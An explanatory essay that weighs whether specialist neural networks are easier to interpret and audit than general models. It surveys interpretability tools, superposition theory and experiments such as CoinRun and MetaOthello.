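# Whether specialist AI models are easier to interpret and audit than general ones

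## What the claim says and how a network is inspected

Developers of a neural network choose its layout and a training procedure rather than writing the program line by line. The procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the network produces the right outputs. The network can work very well even if its developers cannot say how. Interpretability is the extent to which people can correctly say what a network represents and how it computes its output. The research field that tries to increase this is also called interpretability. The purpose of an audit is to find a model's hidden faults or aims before they do harm.

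Developers train general AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, on broad data for many tasks. A specialist model is a network trained for one domain, such as chess or protein sequences. Several proposals for safer AI favour specialists, partly on the ground that their inner workings are easier to understand. This claim is comparative, so explaining a specialist model does not prove it, because researchers might have explained a general model just as well with the same effort.

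### Who makes the claim

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) states the claim most plainly, saying that narrow systems may "be easier to understand mechanistically", that is, in terms of their internal steps. The paper lists this among possible safety benefits and cites two general surveys of interpretability, but gives no argument for it there. Its experiments concern how to make narrow models. The closing discussion offers a reason, though only as a hope. A network's computation across all its data may be very complex, while its computation on any one task may reduce to something simpler: a circuit (a small set of connected parts that together perform a computation), a short program, or a much smaller network.

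If the computation behind one task is simple even inside a general model, researchers could isolate it there without training a specialist. The claim that specialists are easier to interpret therefore also requires that a general model's other abilities make that computation harder to inspect. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether a general model is a large collection of task-specific circuits or one unified algorithm. If it is a unified algorithm, there may be no small piece to isolate.

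Other sources either assert the claim without support or argue for something else. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), a proposal to replace single large models with many domain experts, lists "verifiable specialization" as an advantage because a curated body of text and a strict list of domain concepts constrain each expert. Those constraints govern what goes into the model, which doesn't show that anyone can interpret what forms inside it. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) calls a well-tuned narrow system "auditable, and certifiable" on inputs like its training data, since its behaviour is fixed once its configuration is fixed. But developers can also freeze a language model's weights, so this argument favours fixed systems over self-changing ones, whether they are narrow or general.

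*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) makes a substantive argument about testing outputs. A task-specific system has a known purpose and a known range of inputs, so different evaluators can rerun the same test and check each other's figures, whereas evaluators of a general system must test for loosely defined properties such as "reasoning". This argument would hold even if no one could inspect the system's internals. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues from how developers build narrow systems, which is more relevant to auditing them than to interpreting their internals.

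Advocates of "tool AI", meaning AI that stays a controllable instrument, make only modest claims about how well people can understand its internals. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes a world of task-focused AI services and concedes that "Opacity is the norm, and interpretability is the exception." He relies instead on the systems' boundaries, arguing that information missing from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will be missing from its outputs, that a vision system will not prove theorems, and that engineers can control what passes between components. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* likewise describes understanding at the level of the whole system, where people can follow how the parts work together although some parts may be black boxes. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, treat narrowness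 as a way to limit an AI's intelligence and so its danger. They seek interpretability separately, through a design whose theories take the form of logical statements.

Perhaps specialist models have seemed easier to interpret because so many of them were small, rather than because they were specialized. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attributes the difficulty of explaining general-purpose systems to "their size and complexity", without mentioning breadth. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* says that most systems that predict criminal or insurance risk are intelligible because they are simple. They are old statistical models, mainly regressions on a few handcrafted features.

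### Three meanings of "specialist"

A model can be narrow in its training data, its task or its abilities. It can be narrow in one of these ways without being narrow in the others, and a narrow model need not be small.

| Example | Training data | Task | Ability | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, a protein model (largest version) | Protein sequences only | Many, from structure to the effects of mutations | Strong in one domain | 15 billion |
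| A superhuman chess network | Chess only | Choosing a move | Beyond any human, at chess alone | Tens to hundreds of millions |
| Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model | Broad text | Almost anything in text | Modest across the board | About 1 billion |
| A translation system | Often broad text | Translation | Strong at one task | Varies |

The protein model is a specialist, but it has fifteen times as many parameters as the general model in the table. The translation system does one job but may have broad knowledge, which Drexler argues can make it better at that job. Similarly, Keep The Future Human calls driving nominally narrow but says that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough. Most of today's domain-specific models also combine a narrow job with broad knowledge because, as Michaud and colleagues point out, developers usually make them by further training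 a general model. Inspecting such a model means inspecting a general network. The definition of a specialist given above therefore depends on the data and sets no limit on size or skill.

Careless comparisons confuse breadth with size. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) presents Mini-Enedina, a language model of 37.5 million parameters trained on a single engineering problem, the analysis of Timoshenko beams. It contrasts Mini-Enedina with a general model of 175 billion parameters, which is more than 4,600 times as large. If Mini-Enedina proved easier to interpret, nobody could tell from this comparison whether its narrowness or its size was responsible. Leitão Filho and colleagues say that parameter count does not define a specialist. They also call it an open question whether a model like theirs learns the causal structure of the physics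 or only interpolates very precisely between examples, so training a tiny network on one problem has not been enough to settle what it learned.

### Layers, activations and features

A network takes its input, such as a chess position, as a list of numbers and processes it in layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The results are called activations, and the unit that produces each one is called a neuron. The last layer produces the output, such as a score for every possible move or next word.

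In a transformer, the design behind most language models and many specialists, each layer adds its result to a running total:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list of activations after layer $\ell$, and $\Delta_\ell$ is what that layer adds. The activations at any depth are therefore the encoded input plus everything added so far, so researchers can study each layer's contribution separately.

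A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the king is in check". It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one feature. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and one leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. Researchers therefore look for features as directions in the space of activations, on the assumption that

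$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the fixed direction for feature $i$ and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its strength on input $x$. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, regard this as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. Their definition of a feature is also strict: the direction must predict the concept and must also affect the model's behaviour.

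*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to inspect a network. Researchers can start with a list of concepts and search the network for each one, or they can break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. Specialist models may have an advantage in the concept-first search, because fields such as chess and biology have an expert ontology, an agreed list of concepts and labels. But Sharkey and colleagues also observe that networks predict protein structures from sequences, a problem that people cannot solve unaided. Such a network may rely on concepts that are unknown to experts and therefore missing from their list.

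### The tools

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read one concept from a layer's activations. To look for the concept "in check", they run thousands of chess positions through the network, record the activations $h$ at one layer, and label each position by whether the king is in check. They then fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ is near 1 when the king is in check and near 0 when it is not. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Finally, they test the probe on new positions, and high accuracy shows that the information is available at that layer.

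A successful probe does not establish that the network uses the concept. Whether a king is in check follows from the position, which is the network's input, so a powerful probe could compute the answer from activations that do little more than copy the board. Using a simple probe reduces this risk, as does comparing the result with the same probe on an untrained network. Even then, the probe may be detecting a correlate, such as a nearby enemy queen, or a by-product that no later layer uses. Failure is also ambiguous, since the concept may be present in a form that the probe cannot read. Probes are also limited to concepts that someone has thought to label.

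A sparse autoencoder lifts that last restriction. It is a second network, which rewrites the activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat h$ towards the original $h$ and penalises the total activity in $f$, so that only a few entries are active on any input. Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and name the entry. The method yields candidate features that nobody had to propose in advance, but Barez and colleagues warn that many may be illusory or play no causal part. They also list duplicate entries and features that change with the random seed used in training among the method's failure modes. The reconstruction is never perfect, and the named features don't cover the part of $h$ that it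 leaves out.

A transcoder is similar in form to a sparse autoencoder, but it describes the step a layer performs instead of a single state. It receives the layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output, again through a few active entries. Each entry has a condition that activates it and an effect that it adds to the output, and researchers can link entries across layers into a candidate circuit. However, a transcoder can produce the same outputs as the layer by different means, so a circuit traced through it may not be the one in the original layer.

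An intervention tests such proposals on the network itself. Researchers delete a direction, strengthen it, or paste in activations from another input, then see whether the output changes as it should if their explanation is right. If a chess network relies on its "in check" direction, removing it should lower the scores of moves that get the king out of check. Unlike a probe, an intervention can show that the network uses a direction, but only for the inputs that researchers tried. The mechanism they find may be one of several with the same function, and other parts of a network can compensate when one is disabled. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that steers whether a language model refuses a request. Successful steering does not show that this direction is the only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

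The logit lens shows how a network's answer develops across its layers. Logits are the raw scores that a network gives to its possible outputs. In a transformer, the final readout converts the running total into logits, and researchers can apply the same readout to the total at a middle layer. This gives a provisional answer, which is the move or word the network would output if the later layers added nothing. The lens can show at which layer the top-scoring output changes, but not why. Middle layers need not store information in the form that the final readout decodes, so a meaningless reading from an early layer does not mean that nothing relevant is there.

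### Interpreting and auditing

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against predefined standards, and auditability as whatever makes an audit possible, including access to data and records. An organisation could be highly auditable by this definition even if nobody understood what any neuron in its models does.

The opposite failure, in which people label many features correctly but miss a serious fault, matters more for the claim about specialists. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Suppose researchers correctly labeled such a model's features for fins, scales, water and fingers. The fingers feature would look harmless until someone traced it to the score for "fish". An auditor wants to know that a model has no serious hidden fault,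 and a long list of correct labels does not show that. Tests of outputs do not show it either because, as Barez and colleagues note, they can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

### Four measures of "easier"

"Easier to interpret" could mean at least four things, and a model may do well on one and badly on another. A fair comparison would apply the same tools to a specialist model and a general model of similar size and skill.

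1. **Share of features named.** Of the features that a method finds, how many have a label that correctly predicts when they will be active on new inputs? The total is what the method found, not what the network contains, so a poor dictionary can score well. A ready-made expert ontology raises the score too, without making the computation any clearer.

2. **Share of behaviour explained.** Researchers replace part of the network with their explanation of it and see how much performance survives. Suppose the error is 2 for the intact network, 10 with the part removed and 4 with the explanation in its place. The explanation has then recovered 6 of the 8 points lost, or 75%. This comes closest to what Sharkey and colleagues mean by understanding, which is knowledge of mechanisms good enough to predict behaviour or serve some other practical goal. The figure depends on how drastic the removal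 was, and the missing quarter may hold the rare cases that matter most.

3. **Labour needed.** This covers researchers' hours, computing and expert knowledge. A specialist might need fewer labels but a grandmaster or a structural biologist to supply them.

4. **Faults found.** Given a model with a known fault, often one that researchers planted, do examiners who have not been told about it find it, and how many false alarms do they raise on the way? This is the only one of the four that measures an audit directly. It needs a fault whose presence somebody can confirm independently, and a success shows only that the examiners can find faults of that kind.

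## Theory of how networks pack many features into few neurons

If every neuron represented exactly one feature, an auditor could list a network's features by going through its neurons one at a time. Superposition prevents this because the network represents more features than it has neurons. If specialist models had less superposition than general models, that would be a good reason to expect them to be easier to interpret. The theory gives this idea some support, but superposition depends directly on how many useful features there are, how rare they are, and how wide the layer is, and only indirectly on the breadth of subject matter.

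### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks small enough to understand completely. Nobody knows the full set of features in a real network, so they made up data with known features. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is usually zero, or "off", and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

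$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of constants that shift the outputs. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the total error

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ costs. In a real network, importance would correspond to how much a feature helps with the task. A detector for floppy ears, for example, is very useful to an image classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart.

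Storing one more feature reduces the error on that feature, but if its direction overlaps with others, it disturbs their outputs whenever it is on. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. In a network without the ReLU, interference always adds more error than storing the extra feature removes, so the best solution stores only the $m$ most important features. The ReLU changes this by erasing any interference that pushes an output below zero, and a slightly negative $b$ erases small positive interference too. Most of the remaining error occurs when several features are on at once, which is uncommon if features are sparse, meaning rarely on.

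Sparsity therefore strongly affects how many features a network stores. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always on, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and lost the other three. When they were off 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Importance affects which features share dimensions first. In a larger network with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features began sharing while the most important ones still had their own.

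Features need to share dimensions only when there are more features than dimensions. Once there are far more features than the network can store, adding more changes little. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the number of features stored per dimension depended on sparsity, and doubling the dimensions doubled the total number of features stored.

### Two features in one dimension

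The smallest case can be worked out by hand. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, uses two equally important features that are each either off (0) or on (1). The network has one dimension, with $W = [1, -1]$ and $b = 0$. The stored number is $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the two outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. Let each feature be on with probability $p$, independently of the other.

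| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Stored $h$ | Output | Squared error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | $(1-p)^2$ |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | $p(1-p)$ |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 | $p(1-p)$ |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | $p^2$ |

The network recovers either feature when it is on alone and loses both when both are on, so its expected error is $2p^2$. The alternative is to store only the first feature, with $W = [1, 0]$, and always output 0 for the second. The error is then 1 whenever the second feature is on, or $p$ on average. Sharing gives a lower error when $2p^2 < p$, or when $p$ is below one half. For $p = 0.01$, the expected error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without, a fiftyfold difference.

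Always outputting 0 is a slightly weak baseline. As Shi and colleagues point out, a network that drops a feature does better to output the feature's average value, $p$. The expected error is then $p(1-p)$, which moves the break-even point from one half to one third. This hardly matters for rare features, since at $p = 0.01$ the error from dropping a feature falls only from 0.01 to 0.0099.

If the second feature has an importance $I$ below 1 in the same calculation, sharing gives an expected loss of $(1+I)p^2$, and dropping the second feature (with output 0) gives $Ip$. Sharing is therefore better when $p < I/(1+I)$. With $I = 0.1$, this means the features have to be on less than about 9% of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on the version with continuous values, varying sparsity and relative importance. The networks dropped the second feature, represented it in a shared dimension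 or gave it its own dimension, with fairly sharp boundaries between these outcomes.

The calculation also assumes that the two features occur independently. Sharing loses nothing if they never occur together, because the last row of the table never arises, but it loses both features every time if they always occur together.

### Why a narrow subject need not mean less superposition

This calculation doesn't include the number of subjects the data cover. A narrow domain can contain a very large number of rare patterns. A chess network might benefit from recognising thousands of tactical motifs, each present in fewer than 1% of positions, and a protein network from recognising short sequences found in only a few protein families. Specialist models are also often small, so they have fewer dimensions. Suppose a chess network had 5,000 useful features and 250 dimensions, while a language model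 had 100,000 features and 10,000 dimensions. The chess network would have to fit in 20 features per dimension, twice as many as the language model.

This account fits an observation by Elhage and colleagues that in InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth. Every layer learned from the same pictures, so the breadth of the data can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that later layers have more of these neurons because they detect rarer, higher-level things, such as a floppy ear instead of an edge.

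Results on larger toy models point the same way. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were on at once on average. Narrow networks stored some of the features and ignored the others, even though all were statistically alike. Above a critical width $m^*$, the networks stored every feature. For large networks with sparse features, this width grows as

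$$m^* \sim E \log\frac{n}{E}$$

where $E$ is the average number of features on at once and $n$ is the total number. With $E$ fixed at 50, going from 10,000 features to a million raises the logarithm from about 5.3 to 9.9. The network needs less than twice the width to store a hundred times as many features.

Covering more subjects may add to $n$ without adding much to $E$. A passage about chess seldom involves cooking, so a model that covers both needn't have many more features active at any moment than a model that covers one. If so, a broad model needs little extra width, and a developer who narrows the training data won't be able to reduce the width by much.

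However, a network can store every feature without storing each one separately. In the networks Guo and colleagues studied, stored features outnumbered dimensions both above and below the critical width. Above it, a network stores all $n$ features in $m$ dimensions, so at the same width, a domain with half as many useful features would have half as many per dimension. The total number of features therefore matters here, and this is the theory's strongest support for the claim that specialist models are easier to interpret.

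### The theoretical case for specialists

A network can give every useful feature its own dimension only if it has at least as many dimensions as features. That seems unachievable for a broad language model but might be feasible in a narrow domain. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes sparse autoencoders trained on one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a general language model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million entries. The paper still describes the resulting set of features as incomplete, and reports that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which left roughly 12 million in use.

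Such numbers are not counts of the features in the model, because larger dictionaries often divide a feature into finer ones. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "scientist" feature that splits into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The number of features in chess is equally indefinite, since an attack on the king could be one feature or several hundred. But a network trained only on chess gains nothing from storing features for French grammar or contract law, so at any fixed level of detail it plausibly has fewer features to find than a general model.

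Broad data also contain many pairs of features that never occur together. In the two-feature case, such a pair can share a dimension without interference, whereas two chess features would interfere in some positions. Experiments by Elhage and colleagues agree with this. When their networks had to let features interfere, the interfering features tended to be ones that rarely occur together. Broad training should therefore encourage polysemantic neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) likewise describes training one network on several unrelated tasks as a way to make it more polysemantic. This assumes a fixed architecture, though, and general models are usually far wider than specialists.

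Training on more subjects gives each feature more unrelated features to share neurons with. It also makes each subject's features rarer, but that doesn't make two features of the same subject more likely to share. If chess is cut to a tenth of the data, the probability that two chess features are both on falls tenfold, but so does the probability that either one is on. The expected errors from sharing and from dropping a feature shrink together, so the better choice stays the same.

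Features that share a direction are easier to tell apart when the subject of the input is known. If a direction represents both a fork in chess and a step in a recipe, its meaning is clear when the input is a chess position. Elhage and colleagues found that groups of features that occur together can have nearly perpendicular directions even when the network as a whole is in superposition. On chess inputs alone, a general model might therefore be almost as easy to interpret as a chess specialist.

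This is not good enough for an audit because, as Elhage and colleagues argue, useful statements about a model's safety have to hold for its full range of inputs and also for inputs unlike its training data. A specialist's whole training distribution is narrow, so an explanation that works there covers most of the model's intended use, and auditors have fewer contexts to check. They would still have to consider unusual inputs. The argument for specialists also assumes that narrow data produce features as clear as broad data do. Researchers who favour the diversity hypothesis, the idea that interpretable features form only when training data are varied enough, would dispute this.

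### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two features stored at right angles in two dimensions, with their directions rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't overlap, and rotating the axes to match them separates them perfectly. Whether features line up with neurons depends partly on the architecture. A layer that applies a ReLU to each neuron separately encourages features to align with the neuron axes, which are therefore called "privileged". The running total in a transformer has no privileged axes, so mixed responses along its coordinates are not evidence for or against superposition.

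Training can also put several features on one neuron by accident, even when the network has enough dimensions for every feature, according to work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) reported by Shi and colleagues. Random starting weights can place the features together, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity can keep them there. Narrowing a specialist's data until all its features fit would not necessarily prevent this, but changing the training procedure might. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer reported a way to initialise and train toy networks that gave one feature per neuron, and suggested that in some limits this may not reduce performance.

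People can also see meanings that aren't there. According to Shi and colleagues, a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the examples that most strongly activated trained neurons and random directions, and found coherent patterns about as often for both. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained network comes from superposition and how much from rotation or accident. A specialist model with fewer polysemantic neurons than a general one would be easier to inspect, but it might not have less superposition.

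A network's design can change how much superposition it has, even when the data stay the same. In a mixture-of-experts network, a router sends each input to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Elhage and colleagues predicted that such networks would have less superposition, and *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this in toy models. It compared an ordinary network with 100 features and 20 dimensions to networks of the same total size split into 4, 10 or 20 experts. Networks with more experts stored fewer features per dimension, and the ordinary network stored the most. The ordinary network also reconstructed its inputs more accurately, although networks with many experts came close. In the split networks, there were no longer sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, storing it in shared dimensions and giving it its own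 dimension, so sparsity and importance don't affect every architecture in the same way. If the result holds at full scale, developers could reduce superposition in a general model without narrowing what it learns.

### Limits of the toy model

The toy model only stores features and reads them back, while a real layer also computes new ones, which requires a wider network. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) on simple logical functions, such as "feature A and feature B are both on". If few features are on at once, storing the answers to $d$ such functions takes a number of dimensions proportional to $\log d$. A network of fixed depth and precision that can be set up to compute any ordering of those functions needs a width of at least about $\sqrt{d \log d}$. For a million functions, ignoring constant factors, storing the answers takes tens of dimensions, while computing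 them takes thousands. The lower bound applies to an architecture that must handle the whole family of tasks, so a network with one fixed task may need less width.

A network that has to compute on rare features does not always make them share neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When they instead raised errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large mistakes more, the network spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The features were equally rare in both cases, so the difference came from the training objective.

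Real features are also more complicated than independent on/off switches. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle in two dimensions, and do the same with the months, so it is unclear how many features to count. Features that often occur together can help to reconstruct one another, so their overlap is not always harmful. This could matter a great deal in a domain like chess, where the position of one piece gives information about many others.

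The largest gap in the theory is the lack of estimates for its inputs, the importance and sparsity of features in real models, which Elhage and colleagues list as open questions. Without those estimates, nobody can calculate whether a particular chess network should have more or less superposition than a particular language model.

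## Controlled experiments that vary the breadth of training

To test how breadth affects interpretability, researchers can train the same network design on narrower and broader data, then compare how well people can interpret the resulting models. They don't need to know how many features a domain has. The few such experiments broaden the data in two ways. Some add variety within one domain, such as more levels of the same video game. Others add another domain or another set of rules. Only adding domains makes a model more general, so more variety within one domain can improve interpretability without being evidence against specialist models.

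### More levels of one game

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin. A program generates the levels at random, so researchers can vary how many different levels a network trains on without changing the rest of the game. In 2020, a team of interpretability researchers trained a small image-processing network to play it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward. The network takes a single frame of 64 by 64 pixels as input and outputs an action and a rough estimate of the probability that it will finish the level.

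To find features, the researchers calculated how much each activation in a hidden layer raised or lowered the estimate of success. They summarised these effects as a few directions in the layer's activation space and looked at which objects each direction responded to. Some responded clearly to buzzsaws, coins or enemies moving left.

The team then trained two networks on each of seven sets of levels, ranging from 100 to 100,000 levels. Two researchers independently judged eight features per network. They asked whether each feature consistently responded to the same objects and whether its effect on the estimate made sense. A background object, for instance, should have no effect. The table gives the average over both networks, with the lowest and highest of the four judgements in the last column.

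| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every network completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on, so training performance did not reveal these differences. In the network trained on 100 levels, the estimate of success rose smoothly as the character moved through a level, which suggests that the network had memorised how much time was left. Its features responded to irrelevant background objects. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes similar overfitting in other games, where agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels got through the first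 several but learned almost nothing about levels in general.

To explain their results, the CoinRun researchers proposed the diversity hypothesis: interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data are varied enough at that level. The reasoning behind the "only if" part is that people can interpret a feature only if it is fairly general, and a network that can memorise its training data does not need general features. The researchers expect the "if" part to hold often but not always, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

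Differences between layers fit the hypothesis. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects, and the team found interpretable features mainly in the third of five convolutional layers, where the network locates objects. Earlier layers seemed to rely on memorising the game's few colour patterns. Later layers mixed objects in ways the researchers found hard to decipher, and the game's overall dynamics follow only a few rules. Even the networks with the most varied training were therefore easy to interpret at only one stage of their computation.

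One attempt to extend the result failed. The team retrained the network with randomly generated images for the game's objects, expecting the visual variety to help. They then used a standard technique to search for an input that strongly activates a chosen neuron, but it still produced featureless clouds of colour. The researchers suggest that CoinRun requires little visual ability, so the network can recognise objects from small groups of pixels however varied they look. If so, variety improves interpretability only when the task requires the network to handle it.

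The ratings are also weak evidence for anything more detailed than the overall trend. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one rater judged 53% of the features interpretable and the other 9%. The raters did not see the number of levels, but they could partly guess it from how smoothly the estimate of success changed. They also stopped once they thought the trend was clear, which could have exaggerated it. The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven". Still, the gap between 20% and 84% is large, and every rating at 30,000 levels or more was higher than every rating at 3,000 or fewer.

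The team tested some of its labels by editing the network's weights. If $v$ is the direction that responds to buzzsaws, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes the part of any list of activations that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. Multiplying the next layer's weights by $P$ stops that layer from receiving the buzzsaw signal. In 10,000 test levels, the share that the network failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures because of enemies didn't increase. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised those failures from 0.16% to 4.69%. Failures because of enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, possibly because enemies can turn around.

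These edits show that the labels were broadly right but incomplete. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the unedited network failed 32.20% of levels because of buzzsaws. The edit therefore produced only about 39% of the increase in failures that invisible buzzsaws caused. Repeating the edit raised the share to about 50% before the network's other abilities suffered. The network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the researchers' method had not found.

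All the networks in this experiment were specialists, so the results cannot show whether adding other games would have made them harder to interpret. They show that narrow training data can be too uniform, which is a concern for proposals to build specialists from small, heavily curated datasets. Mini-Enedina, the language model trained on a single engineering problem, could be small and narrow and still have features that are hard to interpret.

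### More tasks on the same objects

Researchers can also add variety by giving a network more tasks within one domain. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks about whole numbers, such as addition, multiplication and reversing digits. They then trained linear probes to read the answers to tasks the networks had never practised, and scored the probes by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.

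The mean score rose from 0.200 after training on one task to 0.371 after training on 16. All the networks trained for the same number of steps, so the improvement did not come from more training overall, and a network with 16 tasks saw far fewer examples of each. However, there was no such trend in a simpler type of network without attention, the mechanism that transformers use to combine information from different positions in a sequence.

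Results were weaker for permutations, which are orderings of a set of numbers. The score rose from 0.207 with one task to 0.308 with eight, then fell slightly to 0.301 with 16. Training on many properties therefore helped, but probes on an untrained network scored 0.215, about 70% of the score with 16 tasks. Training on only one property made the others no easier to read than they were in the untrained network.

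A higher probe score does not mean that the computation is easier to follow, and a network trained on 16 tasks may well have more computation to follow. Meng and colleagues present their results as early support for the idea that varied tasks give networks richer internal representations. Richer representations would be more helpful for checking a network for a list of concepts than for tracing a whole circuit.

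Training on more tasks might also make circuits easier to identify by ruling out competing explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to test every candidate explanation of how they compute simple logical functions. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exactly one of A and B is true". Many different parts of it could reproduce its behaviour perfectly, and the same part often had several valid interpretations. When the researchers trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of competing explanations fell as they added functions, up to four. An extremely narrow task may therefore leave too many explanations that fit. However, the result may not apply to real specialist models, because these networks are very small and a real specialist's domain contains many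 subtasks.

### One set of rules or two

The board game Othello allows a more direct test of adding domains. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and when a player traps a line of the opponent's discs, those discs change to the player's colour. Earlier researchers trained a transformer only on lists of moves and found that they could recover the state of the board from its activations with simple probes. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) invented variants of the game and trained networks on either one set of rules or a mixture of two.

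In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line flip. In another, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear from the board, and the starting layout and the test for a legal move also differ. The same list of moves can therefore lead to different boards under different rules. All the networks had eight layers and 512 activations in the running total. Each was trained on one or two sets of rules, with 20 million games per set.

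The networks in this design are the same size and nearly equal in skill. Chawla and colleagues scored predictions on a scale where 0 means random guessing and 1 means a perfect match with the true probabilities of the next moves. On classic Othello, the classic-only network scored 0.995, and the mixed networks scored between 0.991 and 0.992. Any difference in how well the probes worked is therefore unlikely to come from a large difference in ability.

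Following *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), the probes classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. They worked well for every set of rules, but were less accurate in mixed networks than in single-game networks. This is direct evidence that specialists are easier to interpret, at least for reading a known concept. The evidence is thin, though, because Chawla and colleagues trained every network with the same random seed, so the results don't show how much accuracy would vary between two single-game networks.

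Probe accuracies in Othello also need a baseline, because the moves alone reveal much of the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes on a network's activations with probes that receive only a record of who placed a disc where, which omits flips. When the probes classified squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty", their accuracy was 0.81 from the record and 0.99 from the activations. With "black", "white" and "empty", it was 0.77 from the record and only 0.75 from the activations, so the latter result is no evidence that the network keeps track of flipped discs.

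The mixed networks used largely shared internal representations for both sets of rules. Chawla and colleagues compared the directions that their probes had learned for each set, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between classic Othello and NoMidFlip was about 0.95 in early and late layers. The similarity between classic Othello and DelFlank was about 0.67, but rotating one set of directions to match the other raised it above 0.90 in most layers. The same procedure raised the similarity of random directions to only 0.68.

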